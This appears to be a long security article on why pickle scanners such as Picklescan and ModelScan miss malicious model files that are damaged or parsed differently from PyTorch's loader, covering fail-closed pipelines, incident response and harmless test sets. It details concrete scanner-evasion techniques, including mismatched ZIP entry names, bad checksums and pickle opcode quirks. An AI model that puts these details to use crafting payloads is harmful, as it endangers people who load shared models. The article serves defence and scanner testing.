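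New gaps in Picklescan were turning up more than a year after the fix for broken pickles. An advisory in GitLab's database covers every version before 1.0.4, which came out on 2 March 2026. It gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and classifies it partly as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. An attacker who knows of a dangerous function missing from the list can evade the scanner without damaging the file.

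A proposed change to ModelScan shows why it is useful to measure these two problems separately. In August 2025, *Fix Pickle Vulnerability Detection Gap* (ready-research, 2025) proposed that ModelScan save parsing errors for later and extract imports from partly corrupt files, much as Picklescan does. In the contributor's test on 60 malicious files, ModelScan detected 22 before the change and all 60 after it.

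That is a large improvement, but the test can't show how much came from handling broken pickles. The same change added many functions to the denylist, improved the handling of STACK_GLOBAL and let the scanner continue past corrupt entries in ZIP archives. The contributor says that the 38 missed files included every file based on a published security advisory, and lists several functions that were missing from ModelScan's denylist. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the longer denylist.

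Imports can also be in a second pickle, which the scanned pickle contains as ordinary data and loads by calling a function. The outer pickle's opcodes then name only the loading function, not the inner pickle's imports. A scanner that recognises the loading function can warn about it, and modelaudit-picklescan also looks for pickles hidden inside byte fields and encoded text. The condition comparing S and L covers only the imports that the scanned pickle's own opcodes fetch.

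### Keeping the error in the report

The repaired procedure returns both the imports it found and the error that stopped it. A tool that reports the imports but drops the error can make a partial scan look clean.

In the example where the scanner stops at position 29, the list of imports contains only OrderedDict. If the tool reports that list without the error, the user sees one harmless import and no warnings, just as they would for a safe file. The old procedure would have reported an error, so a repair that omits it can be worse than no repair.

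CodeRabbit found a risk of this kind in the proposed ModelAudit change. The new code returned the imports it had collected even if an error, a time limit or an opcode limit had stopped it early. Other parts of ModelAudit treated that partial list as complete, and could rely on it to treat a parsing failure as minor. CodeRabbit recommended returning a separate value that shows whether the list is complete, and treating a failure as minor only if it is. It also suggested testing with a pickle that has a harmless beginning and a malicious end.

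This warning came from an automated code review, not a demonstrated attack, but the reasoning is sound. A scanner that finds no dangerous imports in the first half of a file shouldn't dismiss an error that kept it from reading the second half. According to its documentation, modelaudit-picklescan prevents this mistake by allowing a "clean" verdict only when the scan is complete.

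## When the scanner fails and the loader does not

A broken pickle stops the loader as well as the scanner, so a scanner that checks everything before the error has usually covered everything that ran. Other files stop the scanner but load normally, so the payload may be in the part the scanner never reached. In the previous section's terms, S comes before L.

A file that makes the scanner fail but still loads is better for an attacker than a broken pickle, because the person who loads it gets a working model. The only sign of trouble is an error in the scanner's output, which may be on someone else's computer.

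Such files exploit a parser disagreement, in which the scanner and the loader read the same bytes differently, or only one of them reports an error. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that Picklescan can protect people only if it interprets a file exactly as PyTorch does. That is hard because, before a scanner can compare any import with a list, it has to recognise the file type, open the container, split the pickle into opcodes and their data, and work out which imports the opcodes name. Researchers have found disagreements at each of these steps.

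### Recognising the file type

Picklescan used to choose its method by looking at the file's name. If the extension was one that PyTorch files use, such as .bin, it ran its PyTorch routine. That routine failed on an ordinary pickle with such an extension, and Picklescan returned an error without trying its ordinary pickle analysis, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025). (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

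PyTorch ignores the extension and identifies the file by its contents. It still accepts bare pickles as well as ZIP archives, so the file loaded despite its wrong extension. JFrog reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed it in September.

Six months earlier, version 0.0.22 had already dealt with one extension problem, pickles whose extensions Picklescan didn't recognise. Anyone can rename a file, so its name shouldn't affect how thoroughly a scanner reads its contents.

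Inspecting a file's contents can also fail. PyTorch's older format starts with an identifying number stored in a small pickle. Picklescan searched that pickle's opcodes for a whole number. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) explains that PyTorch instead loads the pickle and uses the resulting value. If the pickle produced the number by calling a function, the number didn't appear among the opcodes and Picklescan's search missed it.

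As with the broken pickle, any code in the small pickle has already run by the time PyTorch could reject the file, because PyTorch has to run the pickle to check the number. VulnCheck lists every version of Picklescan before 1.0.3 as vulnerable. Version 1.0.3 came out in February 2026, when Picklescan was more than three years old.

### Checking the container

A ZIP archive records the name of each entry twice, in a header next to the entry's data and in a directory at the end of the archive. The two names should match, and Python's zipfile module raises an error when a program opens an entry whose names differ. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which ignores the difference.

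Picklescan relied on zipfile, so an archive with mismatched names stopped the scan but still loaded in PyTorch. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1944* (2025) lists all Picklescan versions before 0.0.23 as affected. Trevor Madge of the software-security company Sonatype found the flaw, and Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1944* attributes it to zipfile checking an archive's integrity more strictly than PyTorch's reader does. A related flaw, CVE-2025-1945, involved altered flags in the ZIP headers. GitLab links both flaws to the same fix in Picklescan's code, made in March 2025.

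Six months later, Picklescan needed a similar repair. ZIP archives also store a checksum for each entry, a short number computed from the contents so that a program can detect accidental damage. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025), one bad checksum made Picklescan fail and return no results for the archive. PyTorch usually still loads such a file because its developers build it with the check switched off, as JFrog found in the build settings. They may have done this for speed, since model files can be many gigabytes long. Since version 0.0.31, Picklescan has scanned entries even when their checksums are wrong.

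The archives were faulty in all three cases, so zipfile correctly reported errors, but stopping the scan had no benefit. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can easily compute a correct one for a malicious file. A wrong checksum shows only that the archive is damaged or that someone altered it carelessly, which is a reason for the scanner to warn the user and continue scanning.

### Decoding opcode data

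The scanner can also find the right pickle and then disagree with the loader about an opcode's data. Applegate and Kellas compared Python's two loaders with pickletools. They found 18 disagreements, some with an automated tester and some by reading the source code. Five of these could get a malicious pickle past a scanner:

| Data | What pickletools did | What the loader did | Status when they published |
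|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers written as text | Accepted only ordinary decimal numbers | Both loaders also accepted other number bases | Fixed |
| Text in various encodings | Did not support the loaders' choice of encoding | Both loaders supported it | Fixed |
| Data that runs to the next line break | Raised an error at one kind of unexpected byte | The C loader ended the data there and continued | Open |
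| Numbers of memo entries | Raised an error if a pickle set the same entry twice | Both loaders accepted it | Fixed |
| Lengths of very long text | Treated the largest lengths as negative, and so invalid | The C loader accepted them | Fixed |

The researchers demonstrated the number-base disagreement with a harmless command. Picklescan normally rejects the function that ran the command, but here it printed an error about the number and then a summary with zero scanned files, zero infected files and zero dangerous globals. Both loaders ran the command. The summary looks just like the one SecDim got from its broken NumPy file, even though this file could finish loading and SecDim's could not.

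The fixes for these disagreements are in Python, not in the scanners. Picklescan uses the pickletools module from the Python installation it runs on, so the same version of Picklescan can give different results for the same file on two computers. Anyone who runs a scanner therefore also needs to keep Python up to date. Even then, the person who loads the model may use a different version of Python from the one used to scan it.

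### Tracking imports

In the last group of cases, the scanner reads every opcode correctly but fails while working out what they mean. The best-documented example is the STACK_GLOBAL flaw from the previous section. An import's name has two parts, a module and a function, so Picklescan searched backwards through the earlier opcodes until it found two strings.

Picklescan's search for an import's name stopped one opcode too soon and never checked the first opcode in the pickle. If that opcode held half of the name, Picklescan found only the other half and raised an error. The loader had both halves on its stack and fetched the import as usual. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes the fix, which extends the search by one position and is in Picklescan 0.0.27, from August 2025.

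OSV lists every earlier release as affected, back to the first in September 2022. The flaw probably lasted so long because ordinary files never trigger it, so testing the scanner only on those would not have revealed it. When Python writes a pickle that uses STACK_GLOBAL, it begins with an opcode that gives the format version, so no part of a name comes first. But the loader doesn't require that opcode.

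GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) reports that ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanners contained the same mistake. Running both open-source scanners would not have helped, since one file could stop them both.

Extending the search fixes this bug, but the scanner still estimates what the loader's stack contains. Simulating the stack opcode by opcode, as Qin and colleagues' scanner DITTO does, is more reliable, but it takes more work and the simulation can have its own errors.

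The published severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matter most. GitLab scores the mismatched names at 6.5 out of 10, the checksum flaw at 7.5, the file-extension flaw at 7.8 and the import-tracking flaw at 9.8. JFrog scores the checksum and extension flaws at 9.3 each, and Sonatype scores the mismatched names at 5.3. Yet with all four, the scan fails and the malicious model still loads normally. A scanner flaw does harm only when someone loads the file, and the scorers probably differ over how much of that harm to count.

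### A systematic search

The cases so far were found one or two at a time. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, looked for them systematically. They searched the code of Picklescan, ModelScan and the libraries these scanners use for places where it raises an error. For each one, they tried to build a model file that would trigger the error, then loaded the file with the software it was meant for. They counted a case only if the file loaded and its test command ran, which ruled out files that only crashed the scanner.

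The researchers found nine cases where the scanner fails and the loader does not. Six were in zipfile, two were in code that does the same task in Picklescan and ModelScan, and one was in ModelScan alone. They tried all nine on four scanners: Picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, Hugging Face's online version of Picklescan, and Protect AI's online scanner. Seven got past all four.

That result is less surprising because two of the four scanners are versions of Picklescan, and a fault in zipfile can affect any scanner that relies on it.

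Liu and colleagues also counted the routes by which a loader can reach a pickle in a model file, and found 22 across five widely used Python libraries. Some files are bare pickles, while others hold the pickle in an archive, in compressed data or in an archive inside another archive. All four scanners missed 19 of the routes, and the best scanner handled only three, and those incompletely. The test payload called a function that every scanner should recognise, so gaps in the denylists can't explain the result.

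The repair would take less work than the figure of 19 suggests. Twelve of the 22 routes are the same six kinds of compression, counted once on their own and once inside an archive. A scanner that could unpack those six and look inside archives would cover more than half the list. When a scanner stops at one of the nine errors, it at least reports the error, but a scanner that doesn't recognise a compressed file may skip it without any message.

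Some of this is now out of date. Picklescan has had 14 releases since the version the researchers tested, according to release dates on the package index piwheels. Version 0.0.27 fixed one of the nine flaws, the one in import tracking, and version 1.0.3 fixed another, in how the scanner reads PyTorch's identifying number. Protect AI acknowledged some of the reports, including ones about nested archives and compressed files, and upgraded its online scanner. More than 40 other reports were still awaiting its review when the paper came out. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole test on current versions and published the results, so the share that would still get through is unknown.

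Loader developers responded in different ways. The developers of Keras, a library for building neural networks, closed one route in version 3.9.0. The team behind TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, replied that its nested archives were an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo toolkit but put off closing another for a year, saying it could not fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable". Scanner developers therefore can't count on loaders becoming stricter, because some of what looks like careless tolerance is a feature that users need.

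### Making the scanner as tolerant as the loader

After each of these discoveries, Picklescan's maintainers could have made the scanner read the file as the loader does or treat it as suspect. For the mismatched names, Sonatype recommended some of both. It advised Picklescan to use a more tolerant ZIP reader, detect malformed archives, log a warning and try to extract the valid files.

Picklescan's maintainers have mostly chosen to make the scanner tolerate corrupted files. By version 0.0.29, its source code contained a file called relaxed_zipfile. GitLab links to that file in its entry on checksums, so the relaxed reader was evidently still too strict about them.

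A tolerant scanner has the advantage of being able to reach a verdict on a file with a faulty container. Harmless files can have this fault too. GitLab's entry on the checksum flaw also links to the weights of an ordinary text model from Jina AI. The entry doesn't explain the link, but the file is probably a harmless example of the problem. A tolerant scanner can read such a file and clear it, so its users get fewer needless warnings.

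The difficulty is knowing when the scanner has become tolerant enough. Picklescan's record over eleven months is not encouraging:

| Version | Release date | Disagreement repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.23 | 9 March 2025 | Mismatched names and altered flags in ZIP archives |
| 0.0.27 | 10 August 2025 | Import names at the very start of a pickle |
| 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 | Wrong checksums, and ordinary pickles with PyTorch extensions |
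| 1.0.3 | 16 February 2026 | PyTorch's identifying number |

Each repair fixed a mismatch that somebody had already reported. With most file formats, a developer could do better by working from a specification, a document that defines which files are valid and what they mean. The developer could implement the specification, test the scanner against it and know when the work was finished. Any loader that then behaved differently would have a bug.

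Pickle has no such document. Picklescan's page on PyPI lists the source code of pickletools as the format's official "documentation", and adds that "documentation == code". But pickletools differs from both loaders in four of the 18 disagreements that Applegate and Kellas list, so a scanner that follows pickletools exactly can still be wrong about what happens when someone loads the file.

Without a specification, there is also no rule for deciding which program should change. Applegate and Kellas reported their findings to Python's developers and found that it was often unclear which program was at fault. By the time they published, the developers had fixed seven of the 18 disagreements and left six as they were, while five were still open. In some cases the developers thought that the extra checks were not worth adding. That is reasonable for people who maintain a loader, since most of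 these oddities never affect a legitimate file, but it leaves scanner developers to deal with the differences.

A scanner can't avoid the problem by copying the loader, because there are two loaders, one written in C and one in Python, and they differ. In 11 of the 18 cases the C loader alone behaves differently, and in three the Python loader alone does. A scanner that matched the C loader would misjudge some files loaded by a program that uses the Python one. In one case, since fixed, neither loader raised an error, but the C loader could read a value as true or false where the Python loader read a one or a zero. Making the scanner more tolerant wouldn't resolve a case like that, because it would still have to pick one reading or check both.

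The format also keeps growing. According to comments in Android's copy of Python's source code, pickle opcodes "never go away", even after Python's developers invent better ones. The comments give the example of whole numbers, which had two opcodes in the first version of the format, gained three in the next, and gained two more in the one after that. The disagreement over number bases involved the original two opcodes. Python no longer writes those two by default, but its loaders and every scanner must still read them.

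The ZIP container is easier to handle than the pickle inside it. ZIP has a published specification, although PyTorch's reader doesn't enforce all of it. A scanner could also unpack the archive with PyTorch's own reader, which would remove most disagreements over the container for that version of PyTorch. The scanner would then depend on a large library and have to keep up with its changes, but this seems better than imitating the reader's faults one at a time. The same approach is harder for the pickle, because Python's loaders can't read opcodes without executing them.

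A tolerant reader can also fail without showing an error. If an archive gives two names for the same entry, a strict reader stops with an error that the user can see. A tolerant reader picks one of the names. If PyTorch uses the other, the reader may scan a harmless entry, report no problems and never examine the pickle that PyTorch will load.

### Treating a disagreement as suspect

A scanner can also treat its own failure to read a file properly as a finding. This doesn't require predicting what the loader would do, because a file the scanner couldn't read properly can't be called clean.

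Never returning a clean result after an error also covers disagreements between scanner and loader that nobody has discovered yet. All nine of Liu and colleagues' cases are designed to cause an error in the scanner, so a scanner that followed this rule would not have reported any of them as clean, even if its developers had known of none of them. Making the same scanner tolerate the faults would have required a separate fix for each distinct one.

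Picklescan does give some indication that a scan has failed. It has an exit code for failed scans, and in Applegate and Kellas's demonstration it printed an error before the row of zeros. Another scanner, modelaudit-picklescan, already does not report a file as clean when the scan fails, according to its PyPI page.

The obvious objection is the number of honest files that would lose their clean result. ModelScan could not read about three in ten of the benign files in Qin and colleagues' test. Those were all files without a valid Hugging Face result, so the share among ordinary uploads should be much lower. But on a site as large as Hugging Face even a small share is a lot of files, and someone has to decide what happens to each one. (Holding them back until then is the subject of the next section.)

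Treating scanner errors as suspicious also doesn't help when the scanner reports no error. A scanner may finish normally after skipping a compressed file whose format it doesn't recognise, or after reading a different archive entry from the one the loader reads. A developer can fix the first problem by counting a file as clean only if the scanner read a pickle in it or confirmed that it contains none. To fix the second, the scanner has to detect that an archive is ambiguous, for instance by checking that the archive's two lists of entry names agree.

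There is therefore a stronger case for treating any file the scanner can't read as suspect by default, since this works against unknown disagreements between scanner and loader and doesn't require copying a loader that has no specification. Tolerant parsing can still reduce the number of suspect files. A scanner can read an archive strictly first and, if that fails, read it again with a more tolerant parser. It should report any dangerous imports found on the second reading, and report the strict parser's error even if it finds none.

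A scanner need not treat all these errors as equally serious. A wrong checksum can come from a faulty download or a badly written tool, so a warning may be enough if the rest of the scan is complete. Mismatched names are more suspicious, because ordinary software writes the same name in both places. An error partway through the pickle is the most serious, because the scanner can no longer reliably locate the next opcode.

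## What to do with a file that cannot be scanned or loaded

A company that scans models before its staff use them needs a rule for files whose scan fails. It can let such files through (fail open) or hold them back (fail closed).

Many of the evasions in the previous section work only against a pipeline that fails open, meaning it lets a file through when the scan fails. For example, wrong checksums and misleading file extensions made Picklescan return an error. The danger is that a person or program will mistake that error for a clean result and load the model.

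### Whether the scan finished and what it found

A pipeline needs to know whether the scanner read the whole file, and what it found in the part it read.

| Did the scan finish? | What did it find? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing suspicious | Release the file |
| Yes | An unfamiliar import | Hold the file until someone has checked how it uses the import |
| Yes | A dangerous import | Block the file |
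| No | Nothing suspicious | Hold the file, find out why the scan failed, and scan again |
| No | An unfamiliar import | Hold the file, and resolve both the import and the failure |
| No | A dangerous import | Block the file |

A hold temporarily stops anyone from loading a file, while a block remains in place unless a reviewer shows that the finding was a false alarm.

A dangerous import found during an incomplete scan is still a valid finding, but an empty list of findings is reassuring only if the scan is complete. A scan that skipped an unfamiliar compressed file is incomplete, even if the scanner reported no error.

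Some commercial products report whether a scan ran separately from its verdict. Palo Alto Networks' *Scan status reference* distinguishes "scan status", the verdict under the customer's policy, from "scan health", which covers whether the scanners ran and why any of them failed. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages for businesses, gives a sample policy for models from Hugging Face in *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*. The policy blocks a model unless its scan is complete and the result is "safe".

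### Picklescan's exit codes

According to its PyPI page, Picklescan follows ClamAV's exit codes: 0 for no malware found, 1 for malware found and 2 for a failed scan.

A single exit code can't express all six combinations in the table. Picklescan's documentation doesn't specify the code for a file that has both an error and a dangerous import, such as SecDim's broken NumPy file. If errors take precedence over findings, a pipeline that treats 2 as a temporary fault could retry a malicious file a few times and then let it through. A pipeline that stops on both 1 and 2 is safe either way. Anyone who needs to tell the two apart can scan a harmless broken pickle with their own version of Picklescan and see which code it returns.

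Other tools avoid the ambiguity by adding exit codes together. In the scanning library documented in Docs.rs' *Function exit_code*, the code for findings is 1 and the code for errors is 2, so a program can return 3 for a scan that had both.

Exit code 0 also needs a second check. *Security-research PoC*, an anonymous and unconfirmed disclosure on Hugging Face, reports that Picklescan 1.0.5 returned 0 for a file even though its parser had stopped before the payload. Users can also leave files unscanned by accident, because Picklescan can filter files by name and skips any file that matches both an include filter and an exclude filter. A pipeline should therefore compare the number of scanned files with the expected number. It should also scan models one at a time, since one exit code for a whole folder doesn't identify the file that failed.

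### A pipeline that reads only the infected count

Programs that call Picklescan from Python receive a detailed result, not just an exit code. A script on Hugging Face prints the full result for a model file with three harmless imports. The result lists the imports and gives separate values for scanned files, issues, infected files and scan errors. But Picklescan's printed summary has no line for errors.

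Before a security fix, InvokeAI, a program for generating images, checked only the number of infected files and refused to import a model if that number wasn't zero. The fixed version also refuses the model if Picklescan reported an error. OffSec's *CVE-2024-12029* (2025) reproduces the code from both versions.

Here is how the two versions treat a file that scans normally and one whose scan fails before producing any findings:

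| | Normal scan, no findings | Failed scan |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned files | 1 | 0 |
| Infected files | 0 | 0 |
| Scan error | No | Yes |
| InvokeAI's earlier check | Loads the model | Loads the model |
| InvokeAI's later check | Loads the model | Refuses the model |

The earlier check couldn't distinguish the two files because the infected count is zero for both. It would have caught an ordinary malicious file in a test, so its developers could easily have believed the protection was complete.

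The fix mainly addressed a different flaw. InvokeAI versions 5.3.1 to 5.4.2 did not scan models by default, and an attacker who could reach the installation service could make it download and load a malicious model. The developers turned scanning on in version 5.4.3, but that change alone would still have let through a file that made Picklescan fail.

A safer order of checks, in pseudocode, is:

```
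scan the file

if there is a dangerous import:          block the file
otherwise, if there is an error:         hold the file
otherwise, if no pickle was scanned:     hold the file, unless it contains none
otherwise, if an import is unfamiliar:   hold the file
otherwise:                               release the file
```

The file has to pass every check before the pipeline releases it. If the scanner crashes and returns no result, the pipeline never reaches the release step, so the file stays where it is.

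### ModelAudit's separate status and verdict

ModelAudit's pickle scanner, modelaudit-picklescan, builds this separation into its report. According to its page on PyPI, every scan produces a status and a verdict:

- The status is "complete", "inconclusive" or "error".
- The verdict is "clean", "suspicious", "malicious" or "unknown".

The verdict can be "clean" only if the status is "complete" and there are no findings. In the page's two examples, a PyTorch file that calls a function for running system commands gets the status "complete" and the verdict "malicious", while a pickle that breaks off early or is too large gets the status "inconclusive" and the verdict "unknown", even though the scanner found nothing wrong in the part it read.

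This arrangement protects even a careless user. After a failed scan, a program that reads only the verdict gets "unknown", rather than the zero it would get from Picklescan's infected count. The user would have to deliberately treat "unknown" as "clean".

The report also separates security findings from operational errors, such as a malformed container, and from notices about the scan's coverage. Someone reviewing a held file can therefore see whether the scanner found an attack or ran out of time.

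A scan can run out of time because the scanner limits how much work it does. By default, it stops after an hour, and within an archive it inspects at most 10,000 entries and accepts pickles of up to 512 MiB. These limits stop an attacker from exhausting the computer's memory with an enormous file, but an unusually large legitimate model may also be reported as "unknown". Its owner can raise the adjustable limits and scan it again.

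The full ModelAudit program also has exit codes. *CI/CD Integration*, a guide from ModelAudit's developer, Promptfoo, lists them as 0 for no issues, 1 for findings and 2 for scan errors. The guide includes sample pipelines that scan models whenever a developer changes them. One of these ignores the exit code of every scan and later counts the problems in the saved results, so the count leaves out any file whose scan fails before saving a result. The sample also names each result after the model file without its folder, so if two folders each contain a file called pytorch_model.bin, the second result could overwrite the first.

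A sample in Promptfoo's *Advanced Usage* handles failures better. It saves the exit code, stops if the code is above 1, and otherwise searches the results for critical findings. People who copy a pipeline from a scanner's documentation should check which of these patterns it uses.

### The case against failing closed

Scans often fail for reasons unrelated to an attack. Promptfoo lists a missing software library, a time limit, a file-size limit and an unsupported format as common causes. A full disk can also interrupt a download before the scan. A strict pipeline stops the model in all these cases, and a faulty scanner update could stop every model at once.

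People look for ways around a check that blocks their work, and software often makes this easy. In *Error Message in Automatic WebUI*, AM1917 posted a warning from an image-generation program, which said that a file might be malicious and that the program would not read it. The next sentence of the message named the option that turns the check off. AM1917 found the warning "very strange" because the same routine had worked with other models. A user in that position can easily conclude that the check is broken and turn it off, and it may then stay off for every later model.

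These are good reasons to make failures rare and quick to resolve, but weaker reasons to fail open. Most of the files that a strict policy blocks may have been scanned successfully. Cloudsmith's sample policy accepts only models that Hugging Face has marked "safe". Of the 9,544 pickle files in the popular new repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, 5,840 had that label. Applied file by file, the policy would block the other 3,704, or 39%. Most of those had a valid scan and a "caution" label, and only 685, or 7% of all the files, had no valid result.

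A company could reduce that 7% by running a scanner itself. The table estimates how a pipeline that fails closed would handle the 685 files, all of them benign, using the percentages that Qin and colleagues report for three scanners.

| Scanner | Held because the scan failed | Stopped because of a finding | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | About 11 | About 154 | About 165 |
| ModelScan | About 209 | 0 | About 209 |
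| Fickling | About 3 | About 678 | About 681 |

With Picklescan, failing open would have prevented only about 11 of the company's 165 interruptions. Those 11 files are 0.1% of the 9,544. The other interruptions were false alarms about imports, and a pipeline that fails open would still stop those files. With ModelScan, failed scans caused every interruption, so a company that uses it alone has much more reason to object to blocking unread files. Switching to a scanner that can read more files would still be better than letting unread ones through.

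### Making a hold short

A company that blocks files it can't scan or load needs a routine for releasing the harmless ones, and much of it can be automatic. The pipeline can start by checking whether the file contains a pickle. Of 1,266 possible pickle files that had no valid result on Hugging Face, Qin and colleagues found that 580 didn't need pickle and one was inaccessible. They checked NumPy files using a loading mode that refuses pickled objects, and files in NVIDIA's NeMo format by looking inside the archive.

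If the file does contain a pickle, the pipeline can scan it again with more time, a larger size limit or a newer version of the scanner. It can then try a scanner with a different parser. In the sample above, the check for pickles and one local run of Picklescan would have left about 165 of the 1,265 accessible files for a person to review, most of them because of false alarms.

Reviewers also need to know how a file uses a suspicious import. Picklescan and ModelScan may report that getattr is dangerous without showing what the model does with it. DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, lists the operations connected to each suspicious import and explains what they appear to do. It takes about four seconds per file. By default, a language model on an outside company's servers writes the explanation, so a company should consider whether its models are confidential before using DITTO this way.

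When a reviewer approves a file, the pipeline should tie the approval to the file's hash, a short value computed from its contents. The approval then covers only the bytes the reviewer examined, and not whatever the owner later uploads under the same name or to the same repository.

### What 685 harmless files can prove

Qin and colleagues inspected all 685 unscanned pickle files by hand with pickletools and found no malicious behaviour in any of them. Given this result, a reader could reasonably ask why a company should hold back such files.

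The sample puts an upper limit on how common malicious files could be. If a share p of all unscanned files is malicious, the chance that a random sample of 685 contains none is (1 − p)^685, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0044. So at 95% confidence, at most about 0.44% of unscanned files are malicious, or one in 229.

That limit assumes that the 685 files are a random and independent sample of the ones a company will meet, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

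- Every file came from a repository with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Attackers often use new accounts with few downloads.
- Files from the same repository usually have the same owner, so they aren't independent. The repositories with pickles held about ten such files each. If the unscanned files were spread in the same way, they came from about 67 repositories, and zero in 67 allows up to 4.4%.
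- Most of the files didn't defeat a scanner. Hugging Face may simply not have finished scanning some of them, and Picklescan could read all but about 11. Zero in 11 allows up to 24%.

The last figure is the most relevant to a pipeline that has already run Picklescan and received an error. It does not mean that a quarter of such files are malicious. The real share among popular models is probably far lower, but eleven files are too few to show that.

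A larger sample wouldn't settle the matter either, because attackers can change the share of unreadable files that are malicious. Suppose a site receives 1,000 files a month that its scanner can't read, all of them harmless, and therefore decides to let unreadable files through. If attackers learn of the rule and upload 50 malicious files in a month that make the scanner fail, nearly 5% of that month's unreadable files are malicious. The original measurement was correct, but the decision based on it gave attackers a reason to send files the scanner can't read.

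Failing closed means holding back any file that cannot be scanned or loaded. An attacker gains little by making a scanner fail if the failure keeps the file from its victims. Unreadable files may therefore stay mostly harmless partly because sites and companies hold them back. Failing closed is the better default for a pipeline that handles strangers' models, with a quick release routine to limit disruption.

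### When a model has just failed to load

Many people load a damaged model file without a pipeline to check it first, get an error and want to know whether something has run on their computer. Most importantly, they should not try to load it again, since a second attempt can run the same payload. They should save the error message and keep the file that failed, because a fresh download may be different.

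Most failed loads have an innocent cause, and the user can check the common ones without loading the file:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The download stopped early or damaged the file | Compare the file's size and SHA-256 hash with the values on the hosting site |
| The download fetched a placeholder, not the weights | Look at the size; a placeholder is a text file of a few hundred bytes at most |
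| The site sent an error page | Open the file in a plain text viewer and look for the text of a web page |
| The file is in a different format from the one the loader expects | Identify the format from the file's first bytes, not its extension |
| A library is missing or out of date | Look for the name of a module or class in the saved error message, and compare versions with the model's instructions |
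| The computer ran out of memory or disk space | Compare the model's size with the available space, and check the system's logs |
| A restricted loader refused an import | Find the import's name in the error message, and leave the restriction on |

A file can be malicious even if its error has an innocent explanation. A loader fails on a missing library only when it reaches the import that needs it, and by then it has run every earlier instruction. A matching hash shows that the file downloaded correctly, but the uploader may have published a malicious file.

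If PyTorch reports that a model's layers have the wrong names or sizes, it has usually finished loading the pickle and failed while fitting the weights into a model. Any payload in the pickle may already have run.

The user should therefore scan the failed file as well as look for a cause. They should use an up-to-date scanner and check that the scan finished. If it did, the imports are all familiar, and one of the causes above explains the error, they can fix that cause and carry on. If the hashes don't match, they should scan the damaged copy before deleting it, because it may have run code, and then scan the new download before loading it.

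The file is suspect if the scanner reports a dangerous import, or if the scanner can't finish and none of the harmless causes explains the failure, especially when the hash matches the published one and the uploader is unknown. It could be a false alarm, but the user should act before they know for certain.

### If the file is suspect

The user should disconnect the computer from all networks. If the payload is a reverse shell, like the one in the nullifAI models, this stops the attackers from sending commands or copying more data. The user should usually leave the computer on, because a payload may exist only in memory and turning off the power would erase it. At work, the user should then call the security team, who may want to take over.

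If the model was loaded on a rented server or a shared cluster, the user has to isolate the machine where the loader ran and tell whoever manages it. Disconnecting the user's laptop does not isolate that machine.

They should then preserve the file and record its SHA-256 hash, along with the repository, the exact version, the time of loading and the error message. The hosting site may soon remove the public copy, as Hugging Face did with the nullifAI models, and anyone who has deleted their own may then have nothing to examine. Storing the file in a password-protected archive with a clear warning in its name makes a colleague less likely to load it by accident.

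An investigator can next inspect a copy of the file on a separate machine that holds no valuable data, using tools that don't load it. Pickletools lists the opcodes. *Fickling*, a decompiler on PyPI, turns a pickle into more readable code and also handles PyTorch files. The imports, the arguments of each call, and any internet addresses or file names show what to search for in the computer's logs and on its disk. If the tool fails, the file remains suspect, just as it does after a failed scan.

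Replacing credentials shouldn't wait for inspection, which can take time. A payload normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loaded the model, so it can read whatever that program could read. People who work with models often keep access keys in environment variables, which are settings that programs can look up. Promptfoo's guide, for example, uses them in its setup instructions for keys to services including Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. The user should cancel every key and password the payload could have read and issue new ones from a different computer, because a new password typed on the infected machine could go straight to the attacker. Each account's records may show whether someone used the old keys after the model was loaded.

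If the inspection confirms an attack, the safest course is to erase the computer, reinstall its software, and restore data from a backup made before the failed load. Deleting only the model file would leave behind anything else the payload may have installed.

The user should also report the file to the hosting site, even without proof that it is malicious, and include the repository's name, the version, the hash and the scanner's output. The site can then examine the uploader's other files and look for the same hash elsewhere. The user should also warn colleagues who downloaded the model, since some may have seen the same error, assumed the download was faulty and tried again.

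## Testing a scanner with damaged files

A scanner can catch every ordinary malicious model in a test and still fail on a damaged one. Picklescan's fault in tracking import names lasted almost three years because normal files never triggered it. To find such faults, a scanner's developer needs deliberately damaged files and must know what each one does when loaded. Buyers can use the same files to compare scanners.

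### A harmless test set

The test files need a function call whose effect is harmless and easy to recognise. Qin and colleagues used a system command that prints "Yippie!". Creating an empty file named after the test leaves more lasting evidence, because the file stays on the disk even if the loader crashes.

As in ReversingLabs' one-byte test, the scanner must already report the chosen function in an undamaged pickle.

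| Test file | Should the loader reach the call? | Acceptable scanner report |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, without the call | There is no call | A complete scan with no dangerous import |
| Valid, with the call | Yes | The dangerous import |
| Damaged, without the call | There is no call | An incomplete scan with no dangerous import |
| Cut short before the call | No | An incomplete scan, and the import if it comes before the cut |
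| Cut short after the call | Yes | The dangerous import and an incomplete scan |
| Damaged before the call | No, if the damage stops the loader | An incomplete scan, with or without the import |
| Damaged after the call | Yes | The dangerous import and an incomplete scan |
| Valid pickle with the call, in a damaged container | Depends on the loader | The dangerous import, or at least an error |

Damaged files without a call are included to identify scanners that label every broken file malicious. Such a scanner would do very well on a test set in which every broken file had a payload, but it would also flag every interrupted download.

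A simple way to make the shortened files is to cut one pickle to every possible length. Removing the faulty BINUNICODE opcode from the ten-opcode pickle in the section on partial scans leaves a valid pickle of 56 bytes. Cutting that pickle to every length from 0 to 55 bytes gives 56 files. Eleven of them contain the complete import of print, but the loader calls print in only two. To get more files in which the call runs, a tester can add harmless opcodes between the call and STOP.

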